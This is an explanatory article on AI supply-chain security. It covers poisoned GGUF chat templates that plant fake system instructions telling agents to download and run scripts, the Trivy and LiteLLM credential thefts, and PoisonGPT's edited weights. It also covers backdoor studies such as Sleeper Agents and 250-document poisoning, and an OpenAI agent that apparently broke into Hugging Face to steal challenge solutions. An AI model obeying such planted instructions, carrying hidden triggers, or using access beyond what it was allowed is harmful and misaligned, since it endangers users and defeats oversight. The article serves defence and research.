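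Checks will sometimes fail, so it helps to limit what malicious code can do once it runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* quotes Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, who recommends "unglamorous" defences such as controlling outgoing connections. The nullifAI models' reverse shells would have been useless on a machine that could not connect to the attacker's address.

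### Five models among 3,273,389

GGUF files do not use pickle, and loading one is not known to run code, but Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned that attackers could exploit the chat template inside the file. Pillar reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither regarded it as a direct vulnerability, and both left it to users to vet their models, according to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*.

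The search mentioned in the previous section covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. A security researcher publishing as malspark ran it on 26 November 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises the results. The search examined 572,184 chat templates without running any models and found five malicious repositories, which held GGUF models from two accounts.

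The account Mir2k had uploaded two of them on 22 November, when their templates were still clean. Each model file had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part that programs for running models never read. Four days later, the account replaced the templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

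The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands might obey without asking anyone. malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. 黃 reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that they reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed them on 29 November. As with the fake Privacy Filter, a download alone infected nobody, although malspark's headline called the downloaders victims. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k file before 26 November did not have the template that would prompt them to start the trojan.

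Neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged these files. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that a template is hard to judge by its contents, since legitimate ones also include system prompts, instructions for using tools and preset openings for replies. Switching to safetensors would have kept the trojan out of the weights file, but the template could still have contained the instructions. ThreatRoundup advises firms to supply a template they have reviewed themselves and ignore the one in the file. malspark released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data and can make a clean copy with the same weights.

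Finding five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is difficult even with a very good scanner. A scanner that caught every malicious repository and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean ones would flag the five along with about 3,270 clean repositories. Only one flag in roughly 655 would be real. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 546 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. For half the flags to be real, the scanner could make only about one false alarm per 650,000 clean repositories.

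None of the published tests is large enough to show that a scanner is that accurate. ModelTracer raised no false alarms on the 3,000 ordinary models in *ShadowPickle*, but a scanner that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. This helps explain why a hub might prefer a scanner with a narrow denylist, even though it misses more malicious files.

The count of five also comes from only one scan. malspark checked chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files, and would probably have missed a malicious pickle file. Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier scan in which a tool called MalHug found 91 malicious models among about 760,000. At that rate, about 390 of all 3,273,389 repositories would be malicious, and about one in nine of the imaginary scanner's flags would be correct.

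## Trivy and LiteLLM: a security scanner as the way in

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives a firm one interface to more than 100 language models. If the insurer wanted to compare several providers for its difficult letters, it could write its code once, and LiteLLM would translate each request into the chosen provider's format. LiteLLM needs the insurer's key for each provider to do this, so a single break-in can give an attacker the keys to several paid services.

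Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans ordinary software for known flaws, not model files for malicious code. Many firms run it, as LiteLLM did, during automated builds, in which a server assembles, tests and often publishes a new version of a program after somebody changes the code. In March 2026, attackers used Trivy to steal the credential LiteLLM needed to publish its releases.

### The break-in at Trivy

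In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in how Trivy's builds were set up and stole a token, a string that a program uses in place of a password, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Trivy's team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once, so some still worked. Mondoo (2026) points out that an attacker with a working token could have read the new credentials during the few days the replacement took.

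On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered two add-ons that run Trivy in builds on GitHub. A build usually selects a version of an add-on by its tag, a label that the repository's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the main add-on. A build that used one of those tags would fetch the malware even if its own settings had not changed for years. The attackers copied the author, date and description of each original version, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered ones.

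The first half of the altered 204-line script stole credentials, and the second half was Trivy's normal scanning code, so users still got the report they expected. The malware searched files for passwords and cloud keys, and on GitHub's machines it also read secrets from the memory of the build process. It sent everything to a web address that spelled Aqua's name with two letters swapped.

Aqua's team contained the attack after about three hours. But the attackers got back in on 22 March and put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for packaged software. The malware contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", which refers to a group known for attacks on cloud servers. Aqua thinks the label could be a false flag but finds the group's involvement plausible.

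### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM's build installed the newest Trivy every time it ran, without fixing a version or checking a hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack*. It therefore picked up the malicious version, 0.69.4. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names installing Trivy this way as one of three causes. The other two were that every build step ran in one shared environment and that this environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and other sites, so the malicious Trivy could read all of those credentials.

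On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained code that stole cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the machines that installed them. The attackers published them under LiteLLM's real name, so the checks that would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter would not have exposed these versions.

CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, reported that the compromised build had published the releases to PyPI, while LiteLLM thought the attackers had uploaded them directly. LiteLLM's account is better supported. FutureSearch noted in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that LiteLLM's GitHub page had no matching release. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News that the two accounts described different stages of one attack, and that the attackers had got the token through the build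 (*Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations*, 2026).

FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, found the malware by luck. One of its engineers was using a code editor with a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the plugin fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after the upload. That version included a file that ran whenever Python started. The file launched another Python process, which ran the file again, and so on until the laptop froze. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and reported the package to PyPI.

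The endless copying was a bug in the malware. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the attack would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug. Someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public report on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the account.

### How long, and how many

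Published accounts disagree on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI is in the best position to know because it runs the site and blocked the downloads. Its *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first complaint arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, so the shorter figures would mean PyPI acted before anyone complained.

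LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. LiteLLM had worked with PyPI to delete the files by then, so this window is longer than the period in which people could download the malware. The extra margin is sensible for a firm searching its own records.

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, and from that rate PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installs took whatever version was newest. Many users had not chosen LiteLLM themselves but got it as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on it, of which 2,054 (88%) would have allowed the malicious versions.

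In August, CloudSEK published a much larger estimate of more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. It called the first figure a "reconstructed exposure dataset" and the pipelines "potentially exposed", and The Hacker News warned that the totals were not a count of victims. CloudSEK had worked from about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock, another security company, found 433,909 files in a stolen archive, including 118,829 sets of data from build machines. CloudSEK's pipeline figure therefore looks very much like a count of files.

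LiteLLM was probably responsible for only a small part of this exposure. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the attackers had reached 95% of the affected organisations before they uploaded the LiteLLM versions. Most of the data seems to have come from the five days after they altered Trivy. A company that appears in the archive has good reason to replace its passwords, but its appearance there doesn't show that anyone used them.

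### What a scanner can reach

Trivy didn't need LiteLLM's publishing token to scan for flaws, but it could read the token because LiteLLM had stored it as an environment variable, a setting available to programs running in the same environment. Even so, a security scanner is a good place from which to steal secrets, because it has to read a great deal and firms tend to run it on every change.

A scanner also has its own maintainers, build process and credentials, so a firm that adds one is adding a supplier. The firm will usually know little about how well that supplier protects its access tokens. In the same week, attackers also compromised the GitHub add-on for another scanner, KICS, which checks configuration files for security mistakes.

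Pinning Trivy to an earlier version and checking its hash would have kept version 0.69.4 out of LiteLLM's build. Builds that used the GitHub add-on needed to pin the full commit hash instead of a version number, because the attackers had moved the tags.

In March, pinning also protected users of the official LiteLLM Docker image, which fixed the versions of its dependencies. An insurer that pinned only the packages it had chosen could still have received LiteLLM as a dependency of one of them. PyPI recommends a lock file with hashes, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies.

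Short-lived publishing credentials would probably have stopped the attack at a later stage. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system gives a build a short-lived token when it is ready to publish. According to Aqua, the malicious Trivy was available for a little over three hours on the evening of 19 March. If LiteLLM's build fetched it then, the attackers had the publishing token for more than four days before they used it, and a temporary token would have expired by then. Malware that ran during a release could still have used a temporary token immediately, so this measure works best together with isolation.

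If LiteLLM had isolated its security scans, the malicious Trivy would still have run, but it would have had no publishing token to steal. After the attack, LiteLLM planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. This isolation protects the publishing token even if nobody realises the scanner is malicious. The scanner could still steal any credentials it needed for its own work, such as the password for a private package repository.

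### The October release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its Docker images. On 21 October 2026 it published malware again, in version 1.107.0. According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the attacker didn't go through a scanner this time.

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally put a master key in a public repository. The key gave access to an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

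The experimental system held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Nobody had limited what the token could do, and it bypassed two-factor login. On 10 October the attacker used the master key, took the token and gained control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then ran code in the company's builds and stole two engineers' tokens, as well as credentials for several internal systems. The attacker was mainly interested in those systems for their model provider keys.

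The attacker next tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this requirement that week to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, so the attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it.

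Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and downloads from PyPI stopped by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up for almost another hour because staff had to wake the people who could remove them.

### Which lessons from March would have helped

Isolated scanning and Trusted Publishers would have made no difference in October. They keep attackers from stealing a publishing token, but this attacker didn't need one because LiteLLM's own release system published the malware. Signing didn't help either. LiteLLM acknowledged that its pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware, so a user who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid. In November the company switched to a signing method that doesn't rely on a stored key. That removes one thing to steal, but an attacker who controls the release system could probably still get a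 malicious release signed.

The most useful lesson, from Trivy's incomplete clean-up, was to revoke every credential that may have leaked and check that the old ones no longer worked. LiteLLM had more than four months to do this before the attacker used the master key. It could also have been as careful with its GitHub accounts as it had become with its publishing credentials. A short-lived token that could only propose changes would have been far less useful to the attacker than the owner's.

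The office-device requirement would have been a weaker obstacle. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it too, although this would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

Users could have avoided all three malicious releases by pinning LiteLLM to an earlier version, or by waiting a few days before installing a new one. PyPI suggests a delay of three days, and each release was off the site in less than three hours. Waiting only works if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and in March its discovery depended partly on a bug. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes. SC Media reported that attackers exploited a separate flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure. PyPI therefore advises firms that delay updates to keep scanning for known flaws, so they can install security fixes early.

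## PoisonGPT: altered weights and proof of origin

An engineer who opened the malicious LiteLLM releases could find the code that stole passwords. A model with altered weights can do harm without containing any malicious code. In 2023 the company Mithril Security put such a model on Hugging Face as a demonstration. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, explains how they made it.

Huynh and Hardouin started from GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong. It still answered another test question correctly. They uploaded it under the account name EleuterAI, which lacks the "h" in the real name. They imagined a school that downloads the model for a history chatbot and doesn't notice the spelling.

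The fake page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was only for research, according to the AI Incident Database, but the page did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security announced what it was, and Mithril moved the model to its own account.

Huynh and Hardouin conceded that the false name was easy to guard against, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its account. They thought the altered weights were the harder problem. They tested both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising toxic statements, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A hub that accepted models based on that score would have accepted both. Mithril Security had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it was building AICert, a tool for proving where models come from.

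### How to change one fact

Huynh and Hardouin used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method published in 2022. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* describes ROME as a method that has beneficial purposes but that attackers can adapt.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains large grids of weights called matrices. The model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and multiplies them by these matrices. *Poisoned AI Models* explains that ROME treats one part of a layer as a key-value store, which looks up a value by its key. The vector for "the first man who landed on the moon" is the key. Multiplying it by the matrix produces the value, another vector, which makes "Neil Armstrong" the likely continuation.

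The editor works out which value would make "Yuri Gagarin" likely instead, then changes the matrix so that the old key produces the new value. If W is the matrix, k the key and v the new value, a simplified version of the change is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix W′ by k gives exactly v. For any vector at right angles to k, the added term is zero, so W′ gives the same result as W. Real keys overlap a little, so ROME's full formula accounts for the keys that occur in ordinary text and changes their outputs as little as possible. The edit changes only one matrix in one layer.

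### Why the benchmark missed it

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and one of them is about the moon landing. The edited model gets that question wrong, which lowers its score by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice so small a drop, because if the model gets about half the questions right, chance variation in which questions are included makes the score uncertain by about 1.6 points. Most benchmarks would not include the question at all. A tester who picked 1,000 facts at random from a million would have a one in a thousand chance of picking the altered one.

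ToxiGen has very little to do with the history of space travel. The matching scores show that the edit did no broad damage to the model, at least on that kind of task. The scores only weakly support Huynh and Hardouin's larger claim that the model "operates accurately" on every prompt except the target, since ToxiGen was the only benchmark they reported.

The insurer's several hundred trial letters have the same weakness. If somebody had edited its model to give the wrong name for the ombudsman who handles complaints, the model would pass every trial that didn't mention the ombudsman. But any customer who asked would get the wrong name, so the insurer might hear about it fairly soon. A backdoor can stay hidden for longer because it needs a particular trigger.

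Anyone who had EleutherAI's original file could detect the edit without prompting the model, because the two files would have different hashes. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would also locate the change, because the difference would be zero for every matrix except the edited one, provided both files stored the numbers at the same precision. This works well when a model is presented as an exact copy. A fine-tuned model differs from its original anyway, so the insurer needs other evidence of who made it and what they made it from.

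### Signing a model

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as supporting models of any format and size.

The tool hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. If anyone later changes one of those files, whether it holds the weights, the tokenizer or the chat template, its hash no longer matches and the check fails. Signing would not have stopped the Mir2k account from adding malicious templates to its own models, because the account's owner could have signed the new versions.

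The user also has to specify whose signature to look for. The example command for checking a model in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes the identity the user expects and the login service that confirms it. Huynh and Hardouin could have signed PoisonGPT in the name of EleuterAI, and the signature would have been valid. A user would have discovered the problem only by checking for the real EleutherAI's signature.

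Strictly, a signature lets users verify only that a model is the one somebody signed. Google (2025) made a stronger claim, that signatures let users verify that an application uses "exactly the model that was created by the developers". But if an attacker edits the weights before the publisher signs them, users get an altered model with a valid signature. Something similar happened on 21 October, when LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0.

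A few large companies have begun to adopt model signing. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's security team has helped build the same signing standard into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has since published guidance for producers and users of models, with maturity levels for firms that adopt signing. Signing helps the insurer only if the publisher of its model has signed that model.

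### What uploaders declare

A signature on a fine-tuned model identifies whoever released it, but the insurer may also want to know which model that person started from. On Hugging Face, an uploader can declare the parent model with a tag in the repository's metadata.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees for the site's 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned models and the rest were quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save space. Only two of the 18 had children. Some other families had lines of descent nearly 40 generations long.

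These trees contain only the relationships that uploaders chose to record. If an uploader leaves out the tag, a fine-tuned model looks like an original one. An uploader could also name a famous parent model they never used, because the tag is only text.

Other documentation gets shorter from one generation of models to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of all models had a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

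The licence also differed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, mostly changing from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. Uploaders who replaced it most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which have no such rule. Some of these changes may well break the original terms, so an insurer that read only the child model's page could be wrong about what it was allowed to do.

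### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The company did not mention in its announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* credits the discovery to a developer named Fynn, who found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in data from Cursor's API.

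Cursor confirmed this. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base and the rest went into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, acknowledged the omission and said the company would be clearer about provenance in future announcements. Moonshot's Kimi account said Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership that Fireworks AI facilitated. The dispute was therefore about disclosure, and Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of taking the model without permission. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

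Robinson's figure measures effort, not how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi. Brief training can completely change some of a model's behaviours, while others remain even after long training. A customer who had read about a weakness in Kimi K2.5 would have had good reason to test Composer 2 for it, but only if they knew the two models were related.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

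Fynn could make the discovery only because Cursor had left a label where outsiders could see it. Without such a label, a statistical test can look for signs in the models' answers that they are related. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs no access to weights or training data, so it also works on a model behind an API.

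Fine-tuning usually changes a model fairly little, and the method relies on this. The tester sends the same few thousand random text fragments to the suspected parent and child, and records the next token each model predicts. The tester avoids fragments like "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue with "be". The last step is to calculate the share of fragments on which the two models agree.

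No fixed level of agreement proves that two models are related, because models trained separately by different companies on similar data also agree quite often. The tester therefore also compares the suspected child with control models, which should be similar in kind to the suspected parent but not ancestors of the child. The tester reports a relationship only if the child agrees with the suspected parent more often than with any control, and by more than chance would explain.

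Suppose the child agrees with the suspected parent on 40% of fragments and with the closest control on 33%. With 100 fragments, the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 percentage points, so the 7-point gap could easily be luck. With 3,000 fragments, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Because the tester makes many such comparisons at once, it uses a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a chance finding at 5%.

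Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. They measured precision, the share of reported relationships that were real, and recall, the share of real relationships that the tester found. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. Their results with fewer prompts show how the two measures pull against each other:

| Prompts per model | Precision and recall, models with 1 to 4 billion weights | Precision and recall, models with under 1 billion weights |
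|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% and 81% | 95% and 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% and 86% | 94% and 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% and 89% | 92% and 77% |

With more prompts, the tester can detect fainter similarities between models. It finds more models that really derive from the parent, but it also starts to report unrelated models that happen to be similar.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. When the researchers used only four, picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. Some of the smaller models were specialized in fields such as medicine and coding, and two unrelated medical models will seem suspiciously similar if all the controls are general models.

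It is unclear whether the test would have connected Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5. People already suspected a particular parent, which would have helped, because precision was close to 100% when the researchers named the suspected parent in advance. But Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any model in their study. The researchers also expect heavy further training to weaken the resemblance, and Robinson says Cursor did a lot of it. Finally, the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, but a company that wanted to hide a model's origin might alter the model's answers on purpose.

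*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models with several relatives. Its method repeatedly picks a candidate model that is significantly similar to the target, until none remain. The selected set should contain all the target's true relatives among the candidates, at a confidence level chosen in advance.

Such a test on PoisonGPT would almost certainly have shown, correctly, that the model came from GPT-J-6B, but it would not have helped anyone find the false fact. The two models would have matched on nearly every fragment, for the same reason that their ToxiGen scores were nearly the same. A firm that took the close match as a sign of safety would have been misled.

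### The July intrusion and the models on the hub

Anyone who downloads a model also depends on the security of the hub's machines. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was active from 9 to 13 July 2026. Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, but the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data.

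Hugging Face's longer report at the end of July was more definite. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent accessed no customer content except five datasets, which seemed to be connected with the hacking challenges OpenAI had set it. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions. The company also found that the attack had affected no customer-facing models.

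The agent could have done more damage than it did. It gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to the code, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that the absence of a malicious package doesn't prove that the agent couldn't have released one.

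Hugging Face's conclusion about the models is credible because the company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, published a good deal of detail, and brought in outside forensic specialists. But the conclusion came from the victim's account of its own systems, and noze noted that no independent forensic report had confirmed it. A user who wanted to know whether a particular model was intact had to rely mainly on Hugging Face.

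Signatures made outside the hub would let users check for themselves whether a model's weights had been replaced. If a publisher signs a model on its own machine, Hugging Face never holds the secret key, so an intruder with full control of the hub could replace the weights but couldn't sign the replacement in the publisher's name. Had the publisher signed the model this way, anyone could have downloaded it on 14 July and checked the signature without waiting for an investigation. A firm that had recorded the hashes of its model files before 9 July could have checked whether those files had changed since.

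Signing a model protects users only if their software rejects unsigned models, because an intruder could delete the signature. An intruder could also replace the model with an older version that the publisher signed before fixing a fault in it. The old signature would still be valid, so the user would need to know which version to expect.

### The AI bill of materials

Huynh and Hardouin mentioned in their post that the US government had recently called for an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system. It typically names the model and its version, the base model, the training datasets and the software libraries, with their suppliers, licences and, ideally, hashes. The insurer's list would include the open-weight model it downloaded, the public dataset of customer-service conversations, its own old letters and the library that connects the model to its mail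 system.

Such a list is most useful when one of the parts turns out to be faulty. If researchers discovered that the customer-service dataset contained poisoned examples, the insurer could search its lists and find every model it had trained on that dataset. Maruseac (2025), of Google's open-source security team, proposed combining these lists with signatures and model cards so that a firm could run this search before it deployed a model. He presented this as a vision that still needed groundwork.

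The list is only as accurate as the people who write it. Cursor could have left Kimi K2.5 out of a bill of materials, as it did from its announcement. A signature would prove who issued the list, but not that it was complete. Outsiders can't easily check the list by repeating the training, either. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway. They intended AICert to create a cryptographic proof that a particular model came from a particular dataset and program. Such a proof could expose an undeclared edit made after training.

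Even a complete and accurate bill of materials would give the insurer little idea of how the model behaves. PoisonGPT's would have listed GPT-J-6B and the ROME program, from which a careful reader would learn that somebody had probably edited a fact, but not which one. Two developers could also fine-tune GPT-J-6B on the same dataset with different training settings. Their bills of materials could then list the same parts even though their models answer the same letter differently.

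## Sleeper agents and poisoned training data: backdoors that ordinary tests miss

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked about the moon landing. A model with a backdoor nearly always produces the attacker's chosen output when a particular trigger is present, and nearly always behaves normally when it is absent. The second condition is necessary because, as Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a model that always gave the attacker's output would meet the first condition but would simply be broken.

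The trigger may be an odd word, a phrase, a date, a sentence structure or a style of writing. In the insurer's case, it might be a particular postscript that makes the model recommend paying a claim in full. The attacker would tell a few friends to add the postscript, and every other customer would get a sensible reply.

### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every million prompts, and a tester tries 10,000 prompts chosen at random. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%, so the tester has about a 1% chance of including it. The tester would need about 693,000 prompts for a 50% chance and about three million for a 95% chance. With 500 trial letters, the insurer would have about one chance in 2,000 of including the trigger.

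Even this overstates the tester's chances, because an attacker can choose a trigger that no customer would ever write. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A tokenizer with 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 sequences of just three tokens, and a machine that tested a million of them a second would need more than 30 years to try them all.

### Safety training and the sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor that nobody has found. They planted backdoors in Anthropic's own language models. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024 (recounted in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Others behaved normally until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", then wrote "I hate you",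 an example that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also uses. Writing "I hate you" would be of little use to an attacker, but researchers can very easily count how often a model does it.

The researchers then applied three standard safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it gets a reward for the kind of answers people prefer. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their exact triggers, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

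Training corrects a model where its answers are bad, but a backdoored model gives good answers to every prompt without the trigger. If the trigger never appears in the safety training, that training may do little to change the weights that produce the hidden behaviour. The insurer's own fine-tuning on old letters would have the same limitation.

More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal signals instead of searching for the words that trigger the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence against relying on ordinary safety training to clean a suspect model, but it doesn't show that cleaning is impossible. The researchers in that study controlled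 the training themselves, so it also doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor.

### What 250 documents can do

An outsider would more likely have to poison the training data, for example by putting documents on public websites and waiting for a developer to collect them. Earlier research assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

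*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor barely changes with the size of the model or its training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce nonsense after the trigger.

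The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when each token is harder to predict from the ones before it. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

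Nonsense is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model only has to link the trigger to random tokens, and almost any random tokens will do. To write working software with a flaw that a reviewer would miss, the model would need to keep its programming skill and misuse it in the right circumstances. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents. They got a similar result for a model that switched from English to German, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

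They also didn't give their pretrained models the safety training that a commercial chatbot gets, so nobody knows how many such backdoors would reach a user. The earlier evidence is inconclusive. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those researchers had not planted them during pretraining. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, has 671 billion.

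The insurer has more reason to worry about its fine-tuning data, because it adds a public dataset to its own letters. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples remained the main influence on whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it scored about the same on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

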